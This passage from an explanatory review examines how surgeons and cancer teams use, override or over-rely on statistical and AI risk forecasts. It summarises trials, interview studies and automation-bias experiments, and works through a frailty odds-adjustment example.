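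The department required surgeons to run the program, but they did not have to accept its forecast. Before seeing a result, they had to tick a box confirming that the final decision rested with the healthcare professional. One surgeon, who found making the predictions "damn annoying", was pleased that the program was only there for support. Nikitaras and colleagues don't report how often surgeons overrode the forecast, which makes the results harder to interpret. If surgeons moved a third of the patients to another group, the 19.1% would reflect their judgement as well as the forecast, but if they almost never did, it would reveal little about what an override can add.

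### Separating the forecast from the extra care

*The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, a randomised trial from Zealand University Hospital, is designed to measure how much the program itself contributes. The plan is to enrol 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. An experienced surgeon assesses risk in one group, and a surgeon using the AI model assesses it in the other. Patients in both groups then receive one of the same four packages of care, so any difference between the groups should come from how patients were assigned to the packages.

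The researchers chose the size of the trial to detect a saving of $94.90 per patient. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the original programme saved about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient, or roughly $2,800. The larger figure comes from comparing the whole programme with the care that came before it, while the smaller one is for a comparison between two ways of sorting patients who all get the new packages. Planning for a saving about 30 times smaller makes sense if the packages produced most of the original saving.

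The calculation of the expected saving assumes that surgeons tend to put more patients into the high-risk groups than the model does, which fits the evidence that surgeons usually overestimate the risk of death. The model would then save money by moving some patients to a cheaper package. The program began by adding care for high-risk patients, but it would now limit care for some patients whom a surgeon would have considered high-risk.

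An error would still do far less harm than after a head injury. A patient placed in group A or B has surgery sooner, with standard recovery care and no extra preparation. A patient in group C or D may wait two to four weeks for surgery while receiving physical training, better nutrition and treatment for anaemia. The researchers cite Danish data and a systematic review in which delays of up to seven weeks did not reduce long-term survival among patients whose cancer had not spread to other organs.

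The main concern is patients wrongly classed as low risk, and the trial could miss moderate harm to them. If about 19% of patients have severe complications, 600 patients in each trial group would give a margin of error of more than four percentage points for the difference between groups. The researchers will monitor severe complications for 90 days and can stop the trial if safety concerns arise, but a rise of two or three points would be difficult to tell from chance.

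The trial may also underestimate how much surgeons can learn from forecasts. Participating hospitals already use the four packages, and Clinch and Ebbesen noticed that surgeons in Køge had begun to describe patients by risk group even when nobody had run the program on them. Surgeons who have worked with the model's forecasts may become better at estimating risk without them, which would be good for patients but would shrink the difference between the trial's two groups.

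Neither study can show whether a forecast should change the decision to operate. In AIDPRO-CRC, doctors decide whether each patient is eligible for surgery before randomisation and independently of the trial. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* describes the same model's later use in simulated meetings at four other hospitals.

### Recommendations in cancer meetings

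Hospitals have begun to use language models in multidisciplinary team meetings, where the main task is choosing treatments. These models usually recommend a treatment instead of forecasting an outcome, so a team that rejects the recommendation is overriding the model directly.

In *Real-time integration of a large language model into multidisciplinary tumour boards*, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested a large language model during live meetings on various cancers. Nikitaras and colleagues report that the AI's input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, so about one in seven changed.

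These figures measure how forecasts influenced plans, but not whether patients were better off, since clinicians at a meeting can change a plan for the worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients' outcomes, or ask independent specialists to compare the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

In a smaller study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), specialists discussed 17 patients as usual and reached a decision before seeing suggestions from two language models running on local computers. This order made the models' influence easier to trace. The specialists could then revise the plan, and they did so substantially for one patient after a model's answer drew attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done.

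The first decision was already on record, so the AI almost certainly prompted the change. But people who have just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to reopen it, so the suggestions probably had less influence than they would have had at the start. With 17 patients, the true rate of such improvements could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

The only useful correction was about a missing examination, although the models often suggested different treatments from the specialists. One model chose the same first-line treatment as the specialists for only six of the 17 patients, and the other for seven. Most of the differing suggestions evidently did not persuade the specialists. Both models were small enough for a hospital to run itself, and stronger systems might have done better.

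Clinicians and AI often disagree because they have different information. Yılmaz and colleagues (2026) compared AI recommendations with those of a specialist meeting for 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The AI and the meeting agreed on 20 patients at first, and on 28 after the researchers told the AI whether a surgeon could potentially remove the liver tumours. Nikitaras and colleagues rightly caution that the AI did not reach this agreement independently, since the researchers had supplied the decisive fact. The eight disagreements resolved by the added information came from gaps in the case notes, so a hospital would be wrong to count them as overrides of AI advice.

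Chatziisaak and colleagues (2025) checked ChatGPT-4's recommendations and the meeting's plans for 100 patients with bowel cancer against a German guideline. When ChatGPT-4 substantially disagreed with the meeting before treatment, the meeting's plan followed the guideline 94.1% of the time. The meeting was usually the better standard in this comparison, though it isn't always. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is mainly a reason not to judge a meeting by how often it agrees with the AI.

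Better evidence may come from Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, a randomised trial of language models in meetings on many types of cancer. It began in January 2026 and has a target of 60 participants, enough to detect a large effect on decisions but probably too few to detect an effect on survival.

### Forecasts for patients considering a knee replacement

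Knee replacement is rarely urgent, so patients have time to think about it, and the main question is whether the pain is bad enough to justify the operation. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested giving the forecast to patients as well as surgeons in a randomised trial of 129 people with knee arthritis. One group used a decision aid that combined teaching material, questions about their preferences and a personal forecast of their outcome after surgery. The other group received teaching material and usual care.

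Patients with the decision aid scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality, which reflects how well informed a patient is and whether the choice fits their preferences. They also felt more involved in the decision. Sixteen of 69 patients with the aid had a knee replacement (23%), compared with seven of 60 without it (12%). This difference could be due to chance, but the trial is also compatible with an increase of more than 20 percentage points in the share of patients having the operation.

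Because the trial of the decision aid was randomised, it is much easier to credit the aid with the higher scores than to credit AID-SURG's forecasts with the fall in complications. But the trial can't show which part of the aid was responsible. Asking patients what they want from an operation might improve their decisions even without a forecast. Testing this would require a third group that got the questions but no forecast.

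## Why surgeons set a forecast aside

A surgeon may set a forecast aside because the data behind it are wrong, the model doesn't suit the patient, or it predicts something other than what matters most. Sometimes the surgeon accepts the forecast, but the patient wants something else or the hospital can't provide the operation in time. These reasons call for different responses. A doctor can correct a wrong entry and run the model again, but improving the model wouldn't change the mind of a patient who doesn't want surgery.

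| What is in dispute | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The input data | Two doctors grade the same patient's general health differently | Check the entry and recalculate |
| The model's fit to the patient | The main artery is too calcified to clamp, and the risk score leaves this out | Evidence about patients with the same problem |
| The outcome predicted | The forecast covers death within a year, but the patient most fears losing speech | A forecast of speech after surgery |
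| The patient's wishes | The patient refuses surgery however low the risk | A conversation with the patient |
| Practical limits | The only free theatre has just gone to a more urgent case | Another theatre or hospital |

Only a dispute about the data or the model's fit implies that the percentage is wrong.

### Doubts about the data and the model

Some of a calculator's inputs are opinions. The American College of Surgeons' calculator uses the ASA grade, a doctor's rating of how ill the patient is before an anaesthetic. *Risk Assessment* notes that this grade substantially affects the result and that raters may disagree on it. Two surgeons could therefore get different forecasts for the same patient even if they agree on every measurement.

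Emergency surgeons also complained that they could not enter some relevant facts into the calculators. *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* drew on interviews with 20 surgeons in one American health system. One surgeon had found a patient's history of cancer treatment more informative than anything else, but the calculator had no field for it. Another called emergency calculators "tremendously flawed" if they ignore physiology, meaning the patient's current physical condition, such as a falling blood pressure.

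Others objected that risks calculated from a population don't apply to individuals at all. That argument would also rule out the surgeon's own estimate, which comes from earlier patients too, and from far fewer of them. To object usefully, a surgeon has to identify something about the particular patient that changes the odds.

Neurosurgeons raised similar doubts about a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour with a median survival of nine to 16 months even with the fullest treatment. Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 neurosurgeons, 13 patients and 14 caregivers for *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*. The interviewers described the model, which is under development at Washington University in St. Louis and uses brain scans and other data to predict how long patients will live and how well they will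 function. They told participants that it was 90% accurate for life expectancy and 94% for functioning.

Ten of the 15 neurosurgeons doubted the accuracy or applicability of such a model for prognosis. One argued that even 130 patients could not represent the variety of the disease. Only four raised the same doubt about using the model for surgical decisions. This does not show that they trusted it more for that purpose, because fewer also saw a benefit in it (seven, compared with ten for prognosis), and some may not have repeated a point they had already made. One neurosurgeon considered the two uses inseparable because a very poor prognosis is a reason not to operate.

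That neurosurgeon would want to know the reason for any disagreement with the program, especially if it favoured more aggressive surgery than the surgeon did. This caution is understandable because aggressive brain surgery can cause immediate harm. But surgeons who ask for reasons only when a forecast favours more aggressive surgery will miss the errors that lead them to operate too cautiously.

Another neurosurgeon described a young man with a glioblastoma in the left thalamus, deep in the brain. The tumour had the worst genetic markers, and most hospitals would not have operated. The surgeon judged that the tumour could come out and removed it, and the patient lived for more than two years. The surgeon suspected that a computer would have predicted three to eight months of survival and ruled out the operation.

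Nobody ran a forecast for this patient, so the surgeon did not override one. But the surgeon's judgement that this tumour was removable would have been a sound reason to do so. *Balancing Objectivity and Humanity*, a paper on the ethics of choosing patients for surgery, makes the general point that surgeons can take anatomy into account more readily than risk tools can. The patient's long survival is much weaker evidence for overriding a forecast. If one in ten patients with such markers lived for two years, a surgeon who had treated 30 of them would remember about three who did, even though a model that gave each patient a 10% chance would have been right.

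### A bleeding patient in a high-risk group

A correct forecast can still leave out what matters for the decision. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) reports this from simulated team meetings with 28 clinicians, 19 of them colorectal surgeons. A team at each of four hospitals discussed the same 24 real patients, who had already had surgery elsewhere. For half of the 96 decisions, the team saw the risk group from AID-SURG, the Danish model that forecasts death within a year of bowel cancer surgery.

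One patient had a tumour that bled continuously. She needed repeated transfusions, and even after one her haemoglobin was 4.3 mmol/L, about half the normal level. Her low haemoglobin, other illnesses and poor fitness put her in group D, the highest-risk group, and many of the team began to question whether to operate. A surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the blood loss.

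The data were correct, and she may well have been a high-risk patient. But the model counted her anaemia and her poor fitness as separate signs of danger, when the tumour was probably causing the anaemia and the anaemia was contributing to her poor fitness. Surgery could therefore improve both. The surgeon also drew attention to what would happen without an operation, which AID-SURG doesn't forecast. The team could accept that she belonged in group D and still decide that waiting would be worse than operating.

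In interviews afterwards, clinicians worried that high-risk patients might miss out on surgery and that teams would question the model less as they got used to it. They wanted to be free to disagree with it, and they seem to have done so. In the patient-by-patient results, teams chose a different risk group from the model's in 19 of the 96 decisions. They did so in 12 of the 48 decisions in which they could see the model's group and in seven of the 48 in which they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the teams were deferring to the model. In nine of the 19 cases, they moved a patient from group D down to group C. Bräuner and colleagues did not report a reason for each change, so apart from the bleeding patient, there is little evidence of whether the teams had noticed something real.

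### Patients who have already decided

Several emergency surgeons said that patients often have settled views about surgery. Some refuse it no matter how small the risk, and others want it no matter how large the risk is. One surgeon thought that most families would accept an operation with a 5% chance of survival.

The glioblastoma interviews suggest that some patients would rather not have the forecast. Five of the 13 patients and seven of the 14 caregivers worried that a prediction of survival could take away hope, and only one of the 15 neurosurgeons raised this concern. One patient said that only God knew how many days he had left. But a caregiver whose relative had gained little from surgery said the family would not have put him through it if they had had such a program. A surgeon who withholds a poor forecast to protect patients' hope could deprive a family like this one of information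 it wanted.

Surgeons may also fail to obtain a forecast for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. One emergency surgeon described making plans with a trainee over the phone and never thinking to open the calculator. Another said that surgeons don't want to look at the figures when an operation is unavoidable, because the figures can only make them feel worse. These surgeons had no forecast to reject, so a study that counted every unused calculator as an override would exaggerate how often surgeons disagree with forecasts.

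### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified exception in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the 90%, even if the formula has an excellent record. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but we know for certain that the professor has one, and it makes the trip very unlikely.

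A close equivalent in heart surgery is the porcelain aorta, in which calcium lines the body's main artery like an eggshell. To replace a narrowed aortic valve by open surgery, the surgeon normally has to clamp that artery. According to *Porcelain Aorta in TAVR*, clamping a porcelain aorta raises the risk of stroke and of debris blocking other vessels. Doctors can avoid the clamp by delivering a new valve through a catheter.

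In *Stratification of outcomes after transcatheter aortic valve replacement according to surgical inoperability*, Makkar, Jilaihawi and colleagues (2014) studied 369 patients whose aortic valves were replaced by catheter after doctors had judged them unfit for open surgery. For 85 of them the reasons were purely technical, most often a porcelain aorta. The others were too ill or frail, though some had technical problems too. TCTMD's *Clinical Inoperability in TAVR Patients Carries Worse Prognosis than Technical Factors* gives both groups' scores from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator, which forecasts the risk of death from heart surgery. The forecast risk was below 5% for 49.4% of the patients with purely technical problems, but for only 11.3% of the others.

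About 42 patients had scores that made open surgery look fairly safe, but their doctors ruled it out because of their anatomy. Two years after the catheter procedure, 23.3% of the patients with purely technical problems had died, compared with 43.8% of those who were too ill or frail for open surgery. The low scores had apparently reflected these patients' general health accurately. They understated the risk of open surgery, although nobody can check this directly because none of the 369 patients had the open operation.

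Some researchers have written such exceptions into their rules. PARTNER 2A, a trial of catheter valves, was meant for patients with a score of 4% to 8%. According to *PARTNER 2A & SAPIEN 3*, a patient with a lower score could also take part if the team judged that a condition the score omits made the true risk higher.

People too often think they have found an exceptional fact that justifies overriding a forecast. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed research in psychology and medicine and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction make more wrong changes than right ones. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) found the same pattern in forecasts of whether sex offenders would reoffend. In all three studies that let professionals adjust a risk score, the adjusted scores predicted worse than the originals.

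Neither review is about surgeons, and in the SNAP-2 study clinicians' judgement improved a surgical forecast. But the study used a regression to set how much weight the clinicians' opinions should have, whereas a surgeon who overrides a forecast outright gives it no weight.

Simple arithmetic shows why surgeons should rarely override a forecast. Suppose a yes-or-no model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and two of its 20 errors involve a decisive fact that the model didn't consider. A surgeon who overrides only those two forecasts gets 82 right. If the surgeon also overrides ten others on hunches no better than chance, about eight correct forecasts become wrong and two wrong ones become right, which lowers the total to about 76. Even a warning sign that doubles the model's error rate from 20% to 40% doesn't justify reversing its forecast, because the model is still more likely to be right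 than wrong.

### How much frailty should change a forecast

Most facts that worry surgeons resemble frailty more than a broken leg. They are common and make a bad outcome more likely but not certain, so the right response is to adjust the probability.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death. The surgeon can see that the patient is frail, which the model leaves out, and knows that frailty is three times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. If 30% of those who die are frail and 10% of those who survive are, 100 patients with the same forecast would divide like this:

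| | Die | Survive | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Not frail | 14 | 72 | 16% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Tripling that gives odds of 0.75, which is a risk of 43% (0.75/1.75). The table also shows that a surgeon who raises the risk for frail patients should lower it slightly for everyone else, or the forecasts will be too high on average.

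If the model already includes frailty, the right figure is still 20%. This patient's forecast would have been about 8% without the frailty, so a surgeon who raises it from 20% to 43% counts the frailty twice. Double counting can be hard to spot when the calculator's form has no box for frailty, because a doctor may already have entered some of it by giving the patient a worse ASA grade.

A factor of three is realistic for severe frailty, at least before allowing for such overlap. *Quantitative futility in emergency laparotomy* uses records from the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (NELA), which covers emergency operations to open the abdomen. Doctors had rated patients' frailty from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Among rated patients, 8.7% of those who died within three days of surgery scored 7 or more, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

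That threefold difference is probably too large to apply directly to a forecast. The patients who died early were also older, with a median age of 74 against 67, and a model that includes age has already allowed for part of the difference. The surgeon needs to know how much more common frailty is in patients who die than in patients with the same forecast who survive. If it is 1.5 times as common, not three times, the 20% rises only to 27%. The audit also had frailty ratings for fewer than a third of the patients, and "the rest" includes people who died after the third day.

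The audit's risk score seems to leave room for adjustment. *Evaluation of sarcopenia and myosteatosis to determine the impact on mortality* lists its inputs, which include blood tests, blood pressure, and the expected blood loss and contamination of the abdomen, but not frailty. The audit therefore classes anyone with a frailty rating of 5 or more as high risk, whatever the score. This ensures that staff notice frail patients but doesn't give them a new percentage to use in the decision.

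*Development of the CAMUS Intra- and Postoperative Risk and Difficulty Estimation Indices* instead proposes letting surgeons add up to 30 percentage points to the forecast from a planned calculator for urological surgery. In the example above, frailty justified adding 23 points, but for a patient who starts at 2%, the same frailty would raise the risk only to about 6%. Adding points makes it easy to overcorrect for low-risk patients, so surgeons would do better to multiply the odds.

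Frailty also makes patients more likely to die without surgery. A surgeon who raises only the estimated risk of surgery to account for frailty will therefore turn down some frail patients whom the operation would have helped.

### Weaker reasons

One emergency surgeon described the profession's attitude as "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt". This confidence is hard to defend, because risk scores usually rank patients at least as well as surgeons do. The Danish and Norwegian clinicians showed a subtler form of confidence. Many thought that their own estimates agreed with the model but their colleagues' did not. They could not all have been right, and people who believe their estimates already agree with the model will see little need to check their own decisions to set its forecast aside.

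*Balancing Objectivity and Humanity* suggests that surgeons' tendency to overestimate the risk of death may protect patients. It does protect those whom surgery would have harmed, but not those who will die without the operation.

People also abandon a forecasting tool after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency. In its experiments, participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. The participants weren't surgeons, but a surgeon might well react the same way after the death of a patient the tool had rated low-risk.

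A single death is a poor reason to distrust a forecast. Four or more deaths among 20 patients with a forecast risk of 5% would be a good reason to investigate, because if the forecasts were right, this would happen less than 2% of the time. A consistent error, like the one in the Istanbul hospital's pneumonia forecasts, would also be a good reason to investigate.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, the clinicians told Bräuner and colleagues that they wanted to be able to disagree. A hospital that allows small adjustments might get more use out of a model than one that insists on the exact figure, though the adjusted forecasts might be somewhat less accurate.

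A recent bad case can distort a doctor's judgement even when no computer is involved. In *Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021), Singh found that doctors were more likely to deliver the next patient by caesarean after a complication in a vaginal birth, and vaginally after a complication in a caesarean, although the next patient's risks had not changed. If a surgeon has seen ten deaths in 50 similar operations, an eleventh death in the next one should raise the estimated risk of death only from 20% to just under 22%.

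*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors trust a program less when more is at stake, and found no significant difference in its main results, which were the physicians' confidence and their view of whether an AI tool had improved care. The 420 American primary care physicians in the study read about a fictional tool. Some had to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, which the researchers considered the riskier decision, and others whether to refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit disorder.

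In further exploratory analyses, physicians in the prescribing group trusted the tool about 0.2 points less on a five-point scale and relied slightly more on their own examination. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians are more sceptical of a tool when the decision is riskier. But they examined many such outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and prescribing differs from referring in more than risk. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that surgeons discount forecasts more before dangerous operations.

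Professional identity and fear of being sued are harder to study as reasons for rejecting a forecast, because few surgeons would record them in a patient's notes. Bräuner and colleagues suspect that some of the worry about over-reliance came from unease at a digital tool advising skilled surgeons. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany how far AI threatened their professional identity. The students felt more threatened than the clinicians, and people who expected AI to improve medical practice felt no less threatened than others. The survey measured attitudes, not decisions, so the idea that doctors who feel threatened override more forecasts remains a guess.

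### Few records of reasons

No published surgical study appears to have recorded surgeons' reasons for overriding forecasts and compared patients' outcomes by reason. Makkar and colleagues come close, but they measured outcomes after a different treatment from the one the score was about.

The largest surgical record of related decisions is in a British report, *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (Loh, Price and colleagues, 2026). It describes 943 patients at 91 hospitals who had a suspected hole in the bowel or a failing blood supply to it. Their doctors decided against the usual emergency operation, and most patients had more than one recorded reason for that decision.

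| Reason for not operating | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Several serious illnesses | 67.1% |
| Frailty rating of 5 or more | 57.3% |
| High NELA risk score | 52.0% |
| Unsuitable for high-dependency or intensive care | 35.3% |
| Too unwell for surgery | 31.4% |
| Advanced cancer | 19.0% |
| Inoperable disease | 11.9% |
| Patient declined surgery | 10.2% |
| Other | 6.6% |

In about half the cases in the audit, a high forecast was itself a reason for not operating, so the cases cannot all be counted as overrides. In addition, 27.7% of patients had no formal risk assessment on record, so surgeons had no forecast to override in those cases. The audit has no separate category for lack of a theatre or a surgeon, and any such cases would presumably come under "other".

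Taken literally, though, the forecasts favoured surgery for the typical patient. The median forecast risk of death with surgery was 41%, while 80.2% of the patients died within 30 days without it. Under the decision rule, surgery would improve survival by about 39 percentage points, more than most people would demand.

The doctors had good reason not to take the figures literally. The score was probably too low for many of these patients, because it was derived from patients whom surgeons had considered fit enough for an operation and it apparently omits frailty. Some patients would also have died sooner because staff had moved to comfort care. And survival was not the only concern for a patient who faced weeks in intensive care and then a nursing home. The audit can't show which of these considerations justified the decisions, because Loh and colleagues report deaths by bowel condition and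 by frailty but not by the reason for each decision.

Other fields have better records of disagreement. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* reports a trial at an American cancer centre in which doctors received emails when a program predicted that a patient would soon change treatment. They disagreed in 44 of 254 replies. Reviewers checked the patients' notes and found that in 27 of the 44 cases the scans were ambiguous or the cancer was growing slowly. Only one was a clear false alarm, and five had no obvious explanation. Most of the disagreements were evidently about how to read uncertain evidence, although doctors answered only about 12% of the emails and the reviewers had to infer the reasons.

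*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* analysed the comments doctors typed in response to alerts that recommended reducing a patient's medicines. Comments that the guideline needed improvement outnumbered comments that agreed with the recommendation. Complaints that the alert appeared at the wrong point in the doctor's work were less common. A surgical program could collect similar comments by asking surgeons to write one line whenever their decision differs from the forecast.

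*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* reports what happened to patients whom doctors discharged from intensive care against the model's prediction, but not why the doctors discharged them. These patients were about twice as likely to come to harm within 72 hours as patients whom the model had rated ready to leave, so the model had evidently identified a group at higher risk. Without the doctors' reasons, it is unclear whether they had missed a danger, needed the bed for someone sicker, or were following the wishes of a patient who wanted to leave.

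## When clinicians follow a wrong forecast

Surgeons lose the benefit of correct forecasts if they override too readily, but they will act on every wrong one if they never override. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a wrong forecast when the clinician could have noticed the error. Following a wrong forecast is bad luck rather than over-reliance if nothing in the notes, the scans or the patient's appearance pointed to the error.

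### How a wrong forecast takes hold

A surgeon planning to remove part of a patient's colon might leave the heart failure field in a risk calculator at its default of "No" because nobody has checked the patient's heart. The calculator might then give a 1% risk of death.

That figure influences what the surgeon looks for next. At 1%, a heart scan seems unnecessary. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues about aviation that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. The surgeon then notices that the patient's ankles are swollen. Without the forecast, this might have raised a question about the heart, but now it looks like a problem with the veins. The anaesthetist sees the same 1% and agrees to go ahead. The surgeon takes this as confirmation, although both relied on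 the same unchecked field.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that can result. Missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as here, is an omission error. It would have been a commission error if the surgeon had already suspected heart failure and dropped the idea after seeing the 1%. The paper also describes anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Needless precision may make anchoring worse. As *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out, a risk printed to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

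A program's agreement with the surgeon can also mislead. A surgeon who thinks a patient is fit may enter a good ASA grade, get a low risk forecast and feel reassured, even though the forecast partly reflects the surgeon's own view. Chatbots are more prone to this problem. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues told a language model to assess each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but found signs that those answers had influenced it anyway.

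### Reasonable deference

Following a tool that is usually right is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to a mistake. If a model forecasts correctly for 95 of 100 patients and a surgeon alone does so for 85, a surgeon who always follows the model makes five errors instead of 15, although all five could look like over-reliance in hindsight.

Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have made the same error without it, so researchers need to know what they would have done unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared physicians' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time if they could see it and 40% if they couldn't. Most of the errors that looked like over-reliance would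 therefore probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

### Experiments with wrong advice

A pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had no such comparison. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 written cases in sequence. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

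The participants made the right choice 66% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right only 48% of the time, so they were not following blindly. But they didn't clearly get better at spotting errors, although they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it, which is below the average for the whole series. The cases differed in content, so this is only a hint that they didn't improve. Many of the nurses may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis, in which case accepting one would not be over-reliance.

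Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet still accepted half of them. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour. This limits what we can learn from *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians how much they trusted the system, and only 17 observed their behaviour. Ten of the 57 reported misplaced trust, including over-reliance and too little trust.

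Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group without ChatGPT's suggestions, so some of that gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

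The same applies to an older, more dramatic result from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. To build confidence, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
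|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A pilot study from the same year, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include readings without AI. Radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormal cases on their own. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 21% and 33%. This is good evidence of over-reliance, because the same radiologists could see most of these abnormalities without AI.

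Two studies measured how often skin specialists gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from an AI, and how often they accepted a correction they needed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. The AI's errors were real, not planted. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists, who changed their answers much less often. They gave up a right answer 14% of the time and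 accepted a needed correction 10% of the time. They were classifying images of skin lesions, a task in which dermatologists may trust their own judgment more than when answering written questions.

Time pressure could affect how surgeons respond to wrong forecasts in emergencies. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. They did this no more often under a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared with the 35% among Chanda's physicians.

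### Evidence from surgeons

These experiments come from nursing, primary care, radiology, dermatology and pathology, and most concern diagnosis. A surgeon can check a diagnosis against a scan, but nothing visible would show that a predicted 12% risk of death is wrong, so over-reliance on surgical forecasts could be harder to notice than over-reliance on a diagnosis.

The closest evidence from a surgical specialty is also about diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees assessed images before and after seeing an AI diagnosis. When their diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors switched to the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. Of the recommendations they accepted, 96% led to a correct diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians made 384 corrections and 46 new errors after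 seeing the AI's answer. In 33 of those 46, the AI's diagnosis had matched the clinician's correct first answer, so at most 13 could have come from following wrong advice.

Heart surgeons have tended to accept plausible mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had at first accepted too much wrong reasoning. That's plausible, though some surgeons may simply have deferred to the experts. The surgeons were also rating answers rather than choosing a treatment.

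Clinicians saw forecasts of surgical outcome in the Ottawa study of spinal surgery and in the Danish model's simulated meetings, but neither study tested how surgeons respond to a forecast with a planted error that a careful reader could catch. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from a surgical society, warns that surgeons may passively accept incorrect recommendations, but the size of that risk for outcome forecasts is uncertain.

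### When catching errors creates more of them

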